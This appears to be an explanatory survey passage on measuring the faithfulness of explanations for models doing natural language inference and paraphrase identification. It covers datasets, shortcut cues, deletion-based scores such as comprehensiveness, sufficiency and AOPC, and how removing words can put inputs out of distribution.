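# Measuring the faithfulness of model explanations on natural language inference and paraphrase identification

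## The two tasks and what a faithful explanation is

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In paraphrase identification, a model must decide whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. Researchers use both tasks to test how well models handle meaning, and also to test explanations of why a model gave a particular answer. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model relied on for that answer. Faithfulness is separate from whether the explanation makes sense to a person, and on these tasks an explanation can easily have one quality without the other.

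Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, discuss an example of each task. For NLI, the premise is "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "a man playing banjo on the floor". The label is contradiction. For paraphrase identification, the texts are "why are vikings portrayed wearing horned helmets?" and "why did vikings have horns on their helmets?", and the label is paraphrase. (One could quibble, since only one of these questions presupposes that Vikings had the horns.)

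### The datasets

The guitar pair originally comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has 570,152 English pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers a photo's caption but not the photo, and asked for three more captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The guitar pair counts as a contradiction because both sentences are assumed to describe the same scene. Otherwise both could be true, since one man could play guitar on a stage while another plays banjo on a floor. Human agreement on the labels is good but not perfect. The researchers collected four more judgements for about a tenth of the pairs, and all five people agreed on 58% of those.

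The other datasets are these:

- e-SNLI adds human reasons to SNLI. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, gave annotators each pair with its label, had them highlight the words they thought essential, and then had them write a sentence justifying the label.
- XNLI has 7,500 pairs in each of 15 languages. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, collected the English pairs and hired translators for the rest. They followed the recipe of MultiNLI, a corpus that, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes it, repeats the SNLI procedure with many genres of speech and writing.
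- Quora Question Pairs has about 400,000 pairs of real questions from the website Quora. It circulates in two versions with different splits, and papers often list them as two datasets, "Quora" and "QQP".
- MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, is small, with about 5,800 pairs, and its sentences are on average twice as long as those in the Quora data.
- PAWS has 108,463 pairs that share nearly all their words, whether or not they are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, made them by swapping words within a sentence or by translating it into German and back. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" is the kind of pair they wanted.

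### Why pairs are different

In a film review, the word "dreadful" counts against the film in almost any context. In NLI, neither "banjo" nor "guitar" is evidence for any label on its own, but the two words are evidence for contradiction when one appears in the premise and the other in the hypothesis.

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) built a model around this observation in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. In their example, a long premise says that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. Matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to conclude that "Bob is awake". Even the simple classifier that Bowman and colleagues tried on SNLI had a feature for every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word of the same part of speech.

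An explanation method that scores words one at a time can give high scores to "guitar" and "banjo" without showing that the model compared them. Methods that look for joint effects only between neighbouring words also miss the comparison, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the two words are in different texts.

### The models

The decomposable attention model first computes a match score for every cross-text pair of words, eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ)·F(bⱼ), where aᵢ is the vector for word i of one text, bⱼ is the vector for word j of the other, and F is a small neural network. For each aᵢ, it then uses these scores to compute βᵢ, a weighted average of the word vectors in the other text that gives better matches more weight. A second network, G, compares each aᵢ with its βᵢ, and the model sums the results to get v₁ = Σᵢ G(aᵢ, βᵢ). It does the same in the other direction to get v₂, and a final network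 predicts the label from v₁ and v₂. With 382,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors, the model reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI. Because it only sums over words, their order has no effect on the answer.

The larger models are all transformers, networks in which attention lets the representation of each word draw on other words. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by architecture. Encoder-only models such as BERT use context on both sides of a word; researchers usually add a small output layer and train the whole model on labelled pairs. The BERT that Chen and colleagues explain has about 109 million parameters. Encoder-decoders such as T5 and BART encode the input and then generate text. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2 generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Further training on instructions turns them into chat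 models, which will give a label and a reason for it when asked.

### The forms an explanation can take

An attribution gives each input word a score for its contribution to the answer. A rationale is a set of words without scores. People often get a rationale from an attribution by keeping the k highest-scoring words, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

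An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several words and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the guitar pair a 0.90 probability of contradiction. Deleting "guitar" lowers it by 0.50, and so does deleting "banjo", but deleting both lowers it by only 0.55. The separate effects add up to 1.00, which is 0.45 more than the joint effect. That difference is the interaction, and a list of single-word scores does not include it.

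A free-text explanation is a reason in ordinary sentences. For example, an e-SNLI explanation about a man leaning over a pickup truck is that leaning over it implies touching it. A counterfactual is an edited input, such as one with "banjo" changed to "guitar" to test whether the model still answers "contradiction". If it does, the model may have based its answer on the stage and the floor.

### Faithful and plausible

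Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will believe that it shows how the model reached its prediction.

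They also argue against using human judgement to measure faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct explanations in advance and score against them. The correct labels don't help either, because an explanation must also cover the model's mistakes, and someone who knows the right answer tends to look for good reasons for it.

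Measuring whether explanations help their users does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

It is easy to slip on this point. Chen and colleagues, whose method puts related words from the two texts into groups, compare it with four others on their two examples. Theirs picks out "guitar" with "banjo" and "horned" with "horns". One rival puts "man" and "a" among its top four words for the guitar pair, and two rivals choose a question mark for the Viking pair. The paper calls these choices irrelevant or untrustworthy. Perhaps they are. But that is a verdict on plausibility: a model can perfectly well rely on a question mark,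 and if it does, the question mark belongs in the explanation. (The paper also reports tests on the models themselves, and those are better evidence.)

### A model that ignores the premise

Models trained on these datasets are likely to rely on strange cues. Workers who have to write many false captions develop habits, such as adding "not" or saying that everyone is asleep. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. "Nobody" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction, "outdoors" with entailment, and "tall" and "sad" with neutral.

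Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions. BERT classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Translation does not remove the problem either. Conneau and colleagues found a word for "no", "not" or "never" among the top two signs of contradiction in all 15 languages. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction that a hypothesis-only model learns from SNLI.

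Gururangan and colleagues have some evidence that models with access to both texts use the shortcut, which its existence alone does not prove. The decomposable attention model correctly labeled 92.4% of the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, and 69.4% of the others. The gap suggests that the model relies heavily on the shortcut, though some of the pairs the classifier solved may simply be easier. The model must also use the premise to some extent, because 69.4% is well above chance.

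Suppose a model receives only "a man playing banjo on the floor" and answers contradiction. A faithful explanation might mark "floor" and nothing in the premise, which would look wrong to a person. An explanation that links "guitar" to "banjo" would look right but be unfaithful, because the model never received the word "guitar". Chen and colleagues criticize one of the rival methods for concentrating on the second sentence and leaving out "guitar". Their model received both sentences, but the highlighted words alone cannot show how much it used the first.

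Comparing explanations with human highlights makes the problem worse. The e-SNLI rules required annotators to highlight words in both texts for a contradiction, but allowed highlights only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair. A faithful explanation of the premise-blind model would therefore lose points on contradictions and score rather well on neutral pairs, because of an annotation rule unrelated to the model.

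A correct explanation is harder to produce without the premise than a correct label. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict labels from the hypothesis alone and another to write explanations from it. On the first 100 test pairs, the first got 66 labels right, while the second's explanations scored below 7 points out of 100. But a correct explanation does not show that a model used the premise to choose its label. A model that has the premise could choose contradiction because of the word "nobody" and then write a correct explanation from the two texts.

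### A model that counts shared words

The other well-known shortcut is word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but if the judge and the actor are swapped in the premise, it no longer does, even though the words are the same. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that support the rule "if all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise, answer entailment", and only 261 that contradict it. They then tested four models on pairs where this rule or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer. Accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the other models on the pairs that test the word-overlap rule, but got 0% on those where the subject and object were swapped.

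The decomposable attention model is a rare case where the design alone, without an experiment, shows that some explanations are false. The model sums over words, and the two premises about the judge and the actor contain the same words, so it must give both the same answer. Any explanation that bases that answer on who paid whom is false, however sensible it sounds.

Paraphrase models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on Quora pairs and got 90.5% accuracy on Quora test questions but 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. After they added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, accuracy rose to 85.0% on the PAWS pairs and stayed at 90.5% on the ordinary Quora questions. Both versions might well call the Viking questions paraphrases, possibly for different reasons. A model that only counted identical words would rely on "why", "vikings" and "helmets". It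 would not count "horned" and "horns" as a match, although a person would want to see those words highlighted.

### From definition to test

If reading an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful, the evidence has to come from the model. Researchers usually change the input and check how the model's answer changes. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of deleting the words that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency measures the effect of keeping only those words. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests in every case, since an explanation is a simplification and will be wrong for some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

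They also point out that explanations that score words, and the deletion tests for them, assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse this assumption, and "guitar" and "banjo" are a clear counterexample. Shanklin and colleagues prove that two deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations of the same answer in opposite orders. They attribute this to the word "faithful", which does not specify what an explanation should convey about the model or which changes to the input are relevant to that.

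## Choosing a score that matches what the explanation claims

An explanation that highlights "guitar" and "banjo" can mean several things. It may mean that the model's answer depends on these words, so that the model would assign a lower probability to "contradiction" without them. It may mean that the words are enough for the model to give the same answer with no other input. If each word comes with a number, it may mean that the numbers predict how much deleting the words would change the model's output. An explanation can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another, and each sense has its own scores. Papers tend to call all of these scores measures of faithfulness, so it helps to decide what the explanation is meant to claim before choosing one.

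In the formulas below, p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer on the full input x. R is the rationale, p(x∖R) is the probability of that same answer on the input without R, and p(R) is its probability on R alone. If the model answers "contradiction" for the full pair, p is always the probability of contradiction, even on an altered input for which the model would choose another label.

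### Whether the answer depends on the words, and whether they are enough

The two most common scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with rationales marked by people, e-SNLI among them:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the rationale is removed, and higher is better. A negative value means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly explain its answer. Sufficiency is the fall in probability when only the rationale is left, and lower is better, although the name suggests the opposite.

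Suppose a model gives the guitar pair a 0.96 probability of contradiction. Rationale A is "guitar" and "banjo", and rationale B is "stage" and "floor".

| Rationale | p when removed | p when kept alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guitar, banjo | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| B: stage, floor | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

B does better on comprehensiveness and A does better on sufficiency. "Guitar" and "banjo" on their own give a contradiction probability of 0.93, but removing only "stage" and "floor" from the full pair leaves it at 0.60. The other remaining words must therefore be pushing the model away from contradiction. Most of them are "a man playing", which appears in both sentences, and a model that counts shared words might well treat the repetition as a sign of entailment. Each rationale is therefore partly right,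 because "guitar" and "banjo" are enough on their own, but in the full pair the prediction also depends on "stage" and "floor".

### Using the whole ranking

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat a rationale as a set, so they ignore which of its words ranks highest. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, takes the ranking into account. It began as a test for image classifiers, in which researchers altered pixels in order of importance and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Chen and colleagues use this version for sentence pairs, averaged over all test examples:

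AOPC = 1/(U+1) × Σᵤ [p(x) − p(x without the top u words)], for u = 1 to U

A higher AOPC is better. If explanation A ranks "banjo" above "guitar", "banjo" is removed first. This lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.74, a fall of 0.22. Removing both words lowers it to 0.70, a fall of 0.26. The sum of the falls, 0.48, is divided by three to give an AOPC of 0.16. The divisor is three because the formula also counts the starting point, where no words have been removed and the fall is zero. A plain average of the two falls would be 0.24. The choice of divisor doesn't affect a comparison between two explanations with the same number of steps, but it can mislead anyone who compares numbers from different papers.

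DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, rather than single words, and average the results. For sufficiency, they keep those tokens instead and average in the same way. Percentages suit their longest documents, which have thousands of tokens. But their e-SNLI texts average 16 tokens, so 1% is about a sixth of a token and 5% is less than one. The number of tokens removed or kept at those two steps therefore depends on how the code rounds.

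Post-hoc accuracy measures sufficiency with labels instead of probabilities. It is the share of examples for which the model predicts the same label from the explanation's top v words alone as from the full input, and higher is better. For BERT, Chen and colleagues' method reached about 80% with four words on every dataset except MRPC, where the sentences are longer.

In the same experiment, the decomposable attention model had extremely high post-hoc accuracy on MRPC with every explanation method tested. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor accuracy of 68.3%. That can't be the whole explanation, because post-hoc accuracy compares the model's new label with its old one, not the correct one. About two thirds of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model this weak may be answering "paraphrase" nearly every time, in which case almost any four words would reproduce its label and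 give a high score.

The degradation score combines two removal orders. Researchers remove words from the most relevant down, then start again and remove them from the least relevant up. They first rescale the probabilities so that the full input counts as 1 and an input with every word removed counts as 0:

S = (p(altered input) − p(empty input)) / (p(full input) − p(empty input))

The score is the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve, and higher is better. With a good ranking, the probability falls slowly in the least-relevant-first order and quickly in the most-relevant-first order. The score therefore also reflects the bottom of the ranking, which has little effect on AOPC.

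The choice of score can change which method looks good. Chen and colleagues compared five methods using the decomposable attention model on e-SNLI. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's answers on many altered copies of the input, came last on AOPC with 0.286 but second on the degradation score with 0.502. IBA, which adds noise to limit how much information each word contributes, came second on AOPC with 0.354 but fourth on degradation with 0.423. LIME was poor at finding the important words but good at ordering the unimportant ones, which IBA put in the wrong order. The order of the unimportant words matters little if users will only see the top four words.

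The rescaling is unreliable when the model gives nearly the same probability to the full input and to an empty one, because dividing by that tiny difference makes small changes in between very large. This probably explains why all five degradation scores for the decomposable attention model on MRPC were between 1.37 and 2.79, even though the area between two curves that stay between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1.

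### Whether the numbers predict the change

An attribution of 0.22 for "banjo" could mean that deleting "banjo" lowers the probability by 0.22. None of the scores so far test this, since they use only the order of the words. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that does:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (p(x) − p(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change to the input. For words, I can be a list of ones and zeros that marks which words to delete, so I·φ is the sum of the attributions of the deleted words. This sum is the predicted fall, p(x) − p(x − I) is the actual fall, and E is the average over the changes the researcher chooses. A lower score is better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

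To continue the invented example, suppose that deleting "guitar" alone lowers the probability by 0.20. An attribution of 0.22 for "banjo" and 0.20 for "guitar" predicts both single deletions correctly. It also predicts that deleting both words will lower the probability by 0.42, but the actual fall is 0.26. An attribution of 0.13 for each word gets the joint deletion right but both single deletions wrong. Because the words interact, no pair of numbers gets all three right. If the three deletions are equally likely, the best compromise is about 0.167 for "banjo" and 0.147 for "guitar", which mispredicts each deletion by about 0.05.

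The best attribution therefore depends largely on which deletions the researcher tries, and Yeh and colleagues prove this in general. If the changes are tiny adjustments to one input value at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input value. If each change removes one input completely, the best explanation is the measured effect of each removal. If the changes remove sets of inputs with a particular weighting, the best explanation is the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

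Faithfulness correlation is a more forgiving relative of infidelity. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

corr(Σ φᵢ for the words in S, p(x) − p(x with S replaced))

where S ranges over sets of words of one fixed size and "replaced" means set to some neutral baseline value. Higher is better and the maximum is 1. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves this correlation unchanged but ruins the infidelity. It is the right score if the numbers are only supposed to be proportional to the effects, and the wrong one if they are supposed to equal them. The size of S matters too. With one word at a time, the correlation contains no information about interactions.

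Bhatt and colleagues test a random sample of sets and warn that this may make their estimate inaccurate. Sampling is often unnecessary on these tasks. The guitar pair, for example, has 15 words and so 105 possible sets of two, and a computer can easily test all of them.

### Three choices inside every score

Shanklin and colleagues show how these scores are related by breaking each into three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness compares the original only with the input minus the rationale and measures the fall in probability. AOPC uses the same measure but averages it over several altered inputs. Sufficiency compares the original with the rationale alone, and a high probability there improves the score. Infidelity uses the squared error of a prediction as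 its assessment, and faithfulness correlation combines its assessments by correlation instead of averaging.

They rewrite eight published scores in this form and show that each rewritten score ranks explanations exactly as the original did. Unlike AOPC, one of the eight, the prediction gap on important features, increases with any change in probability, up or down, so an explanation can score higher by selecting words whose removal makes the model more confident. The scheme does not cover scores that involve retraining the model.

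The proof that common scores can disagree uses a small artificial model with four features that are each present or absent. With all four present its output is 20. Removing only feature 1 lowers the output by 12, and removing only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Shanklin and colleagues then score three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features as the rationale:

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
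|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one score. The attribution in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 on their own give an output of only 1, so as a rationale they score very poorly on sufficiency. Dividing all the values by 20 turns the outputs into probabilities without changing the rankings.

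The proof shows that the scores can disagree even in a model where adding a feature never lowers the output. That makes it more convincing than the guitar example, where the reversal relied on words that counted against the answer.

An artificial model shows that reversals are possible but not that they are common. DeYoung and colleagues' results on e-SNLI include a real one. They compared attention weights, which record how strongly the model's final layers draw on each word, with randomly chosen words. Attention did slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) and clearly worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). LIME did best on both scores, with 0.437 for comprehensiveness and 0.389 for sufficiency. When one method is far enough ahead of the others, the choice of score doesn't change which method ranks first.

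Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, found that different types of explanation tended to do best on comprehensiveness and on sufficiency. They tested BERT and BART on SNLI and a fact-checking dataset, with three techniques for each type, which made twelve comparisons. Explanations that scored single words were the most comprehensive in seven of the twelve, while explanations that paired a phrase in one text with a phrase in the other were the most sufficient in seven. A paper that reported only one of these scores could therefore have recommended either type, depending on which score it used. Sun and colleagues think that whole phrases give the model more coherent text to work with when the rest of the input is removed, but also bring in words that contribute nothing to the answer.

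### Is the disagreement just measurement error?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency may both be poor measures of the same property, so disagreement between them does not show that they measure different properties.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability tests from psychology to scores that rate explanations of an image classifier. They checked whether a score ranked the explanation methods in the same order on every image, and whether different scores agreed about the same explanations. They found that the scores could be unreliable on individual images, that implementation details affected them significantly, and that the scores did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

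Shanklin and colleagues think that results like these are mostly not due to faults in the tests, although psychologists would normally treat them that way. An error is a gap between a measurement and the quantity it is meant to capture, but these scores are formulas for different quantities, and a computer can calculate each of them exactly. Shanklin and colleagues also argue that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of highlighted words does not make one on its own. What the list claims depends on what people use it for, so the choice of score must depend on that use.

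They are right about the guitar example. The four altered probabilities contain no noise, so running the model again would give the same numbers. No amount of extra data would make the two rankings agree.

That defence does not cover every disagreement. If two researchers calculate faithfulness correlation from different random samples of word sets and get different rankings, the difference is ordinary measurement error and will shrink as they test more sets. Disagreements caused by the choice of what replaces a removed word or pixel are harder to classify. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion scores is highly sensitive to this choice. Each replacement arguably defines a different quantity, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model depends on "banjo" usually doesn't care whether a blank or a mask symbol replaces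 it. And if the altered text is too unnatural for the model to handle normally, the score is a bad measurement of what the researcher wanted to know. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether these disagreements reflect different quantities or measurement error. That seems fair, but it is a large exception because every score in this section requires replacing or deleting part of the input.

A rough way to tell the cases apart is to fix the claim, for example "the answer depends on these words", and then vary only the details of the test. Any remaining disagreement is a measurement problem and needs a better procedure. Checking whether the score would detect a false explanation requires separate tests.

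### How far the use settles the choice

Shanklin and colleagues try out their argument on the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down for credit, which have to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, calculated relative to an approved applicant. The purpose of the notice helps with part of this method, the choice of approved applicant. The notice should show people where they fell short, so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualified.

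The purpose of an explanation gives much less help when factors interact. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time would solve this problem, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so both are ranked as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supplies competing considerations here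 but no rule. Their case therefore supports the claim that an explanation's use rules out some scores, but not the stronger claim that it settles the choice.

Both patterns occur in sentence pairs. "Guitar" and "banjo" resemble the factors that only matter together, because the contradiction disappears if either word is missing. The shortcuts in SNLI resemble the penalty with two triggers. If a hypothesis contains both "nobody" and "sleeping", either word alone may lead a model to answer "contradiction", so deleting "nobody" may have almost no effect.

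A developer who wants to find shortcuts, such as "nobody" being enough for a contradiction whatever the premise says, should look at sufficiency. Comprehensiveness could miss this shortcut because it gives "nobody" a low score whenever a second cue is present. But someone who wants to know whether a typing error in one word decided the answer needs comprehensiveness, which measures what happens without that word. A researcher who wants to add up attributions, for example to compare the totals for the premise and the hypothesis, needs attributions that predict the effect of changing several words at once, and should report infidelity on sets of words. When the intended use is vague, as it is in most papers that introduce a new explanation method, there is little reason to prefer one score, and it is sensible to report at least comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

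### Probabilities or labels

Sun and colleagues base their scores on the model's labels instead of its probabilities. Their comprehensiveness is the share of tests in which removing the top words changes the label, and their sufficiency is the share in which the top words alone preserve it. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency.

Users see labels, and a change of label is easy to understand, but comparing only labels discards a lot of information. In the guitar example, every altered input has a contradiction probability of at least 0.60, so the label never changes. Both rationales would get 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency, which would hide the disagreement between them and every other difference. Probabilities are the better choice for a single pair. The label version becomes more informative over thousands of pairs, though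 it still provides no information about predictions that are too confident for removing a few words to change the label.

The number of labels also affects whether a given fall in probability changes the model's answer. In paraphrase identification, which has two labels, the answer changes exactly when the probability of the originally predicted label drops below 0.5. In NLI, which has three, "contradiction" can remain the top label at 0.40.

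Probabilities also have a drawback, because they depend on the model's confidence and its sensitivity to missing words. The highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking could reach differ between models, so raw values are safer for comparing explanations of one model than for comparing models.

### How many words to remove

Removing more words usually lowers the probability further, so a long rationale has an advantage on comprehensiveness. It usually has one on sufficiency too, because it keeps more of the input. A fair comparison needs equal numbers of words, which takes care when explanations differ in form, because the top item may be one word, a pair of words or a pair of phrases. Sun and colleagues count the distinct tokens in the top phrase pairs for each example, then take as many single words or word pairs as they need to reach the same number. Their random baseline removes the same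 number of tokens on average.

DeYoung and colleagues set the number of tokens for their basic scores to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This is convenient, but the average reflects how much text people marked, not how much the model used. In e-SNLI, it also partly reflects the annotation rules, which differed by label.

Chen and colleagues remove up to ten words on every dataset. The average sentence has about 10 words in e-SNLI and 22 in MRPC, so ten words is roughly half of an e-SNLI pair and less than a quarter of an MRPC pair. Their method's AOPC for BERT is 0.319 on e-SNLI and 0.200 on MRPC, and sentence length may explain some of that gap. Showing the whole curve, from one word removed to about half of the input, would be better because readers could see whether the ranking of methods changes.

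### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions, such as what counts as the absence of a feature, and they propose a ten-item checklist for stating them. Faithfulness scores also depend on assumptions, so "Faithfulness: 0.31" is close to meaningless by itself. A reader needs to know the claim under test, the formula with its divisor and direction, how many words were replaced, what replaced them, and whether the value is a change in probability or a count of labels. The score for randomly chosen words should be reported next to it. For example, DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency of 0.583 for attention is hard to judge without knowing that random words got 0.487.

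Results for each label should also appear separately. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that even rationales marked by people do not necessarily score well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and that their scores vary greatly between models and between classes. The paper proposes a normalization that accounts for the model's baseline behaviour. In NLI, for example, a model may answer "neutral" whenever it has little to go on. Almost any handful of words will then be sufficient for a neutral answer, and an average over the three labels will make the explanations look better than they are for entailment and contradiction.

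## Removing words without spoiling the test

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC all compare a model's answer on a full pair with its answer on the same pair with words removed. But NLI and paraphrase models learn from whole sentences. Training on sentences like "a man playing banjo on the floor" gives a model little guidance on what to do with "a man playing on the". Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. If removing words lowers the probability of contradiction, the cause may be the lost evidence or the damage to the sentence.

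Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this usual statement of the problem unsatisfactory. They point out that, for a particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the probability to fall. A model that could handle broken sentences normally would be a different model. They object instead to the source of the model's answer on a broken sentence. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then tests each word by replacing it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word. The input is now always the same symbol, which never occurred in the training for this task. The model's answer therefore depends largely on accidents such as the random starting values of its weights, and that answer is used to calculate every importance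 score. People who read that "dreadful" was important expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, so it misleads them even when it is calculated correctly.

### Short pairs lose their meaning quickly

Deleting four words from a long document rarely changes its meaning, but the hypothesis in the guitar pair has only seven words. Without "banjo" it becomes "a man playing on the floor", which still contradicts the premise. Without "on the floor" as well, it becomes "a man playing", which the premise entails. A perfect model should then switch to "entailment", and its probability of contradiction should fall to nearly zero. The fall is partly genuine, because the answer did depend on those four words, but the model has also received a new and complete question with a different correct answer. Removing the remaining three words leaves no hypothesis, yet the model still has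 to choose one of three labels.

Deleting words changes the correct label even more easily for paraphrase pairs. Without "horned", the first Viking question asks why people portray Vikings wearing helmets, which is no longer a paraphrase of the second. Deleting almost any content word from only one of the texts has this effect. A model that does the task well will therefore respond to nearly every such deletion, so a good explanation can score only slightly better than a random choice of content words. Deletion can also create paraphrases. Removing the place names from the PAWS pair about flights between New York and Florida leaves two identical phrases.

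Sufficiency tests remove more of the input. Hase and colleagues keep between 5% and 50% of the tokens, rounding up. Their SNLI pairs average about 24 tokens, so the smallest rationale for a typical pair has two tokens and may well leave one of the texts empty.

### What to put in the gap

There are several ways to remove a word from a transformer's input:

- Deletion closes the gap, so the later words move to new positions and nothing shows that a word is missing.
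- A mask token keeps the positions and marks the gap. BERT-type models met this token in pre-training, usually for 12% or 15% of the tokens, but ordinary training on labelled pairs does not include it.
- A zero vector replaces the numbers that represent the word with zeros.
- An attention mask leaves the positions alone but stops the rest of the network from drawing on the removed word.
- Replacement words fill the gap with likely words from a language model. The researcher averages the predictions over several fillings.

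Hase and colleagues compared all five methods on SNLI and a film-review dataset, with ten training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and the attention mask. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the next option by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Replacement words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

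That last result is surprising, because replacement words produce the most natural text, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage in two ways. It measured accuracy against the original label, and a fluent replacement can change the correct label. If BERT replaces "not" with "still" in "the man is not sleeping", the new sentence is natural but means the opposite. Hase and colleagues also took a majority vote over ten random removals per example for the other four options, but used only one for replacement words, which took over ten times as long. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy can fall misleadingly even when the text is fluent, but not that fluent sentences are less familiar to the model than sentences with masks.

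### Training the model on masked inputs

If broken sentences are a problem because the training data has none, the most direct remedy is to add some. Hase and colleagues do it this way:

1. For every training example, make a copy with random tokens removed, leaving 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them.
2. Give the copy the original label and train the model on both versions.
3. Compute the explanations and their scores on this model, using the same kind of removal.

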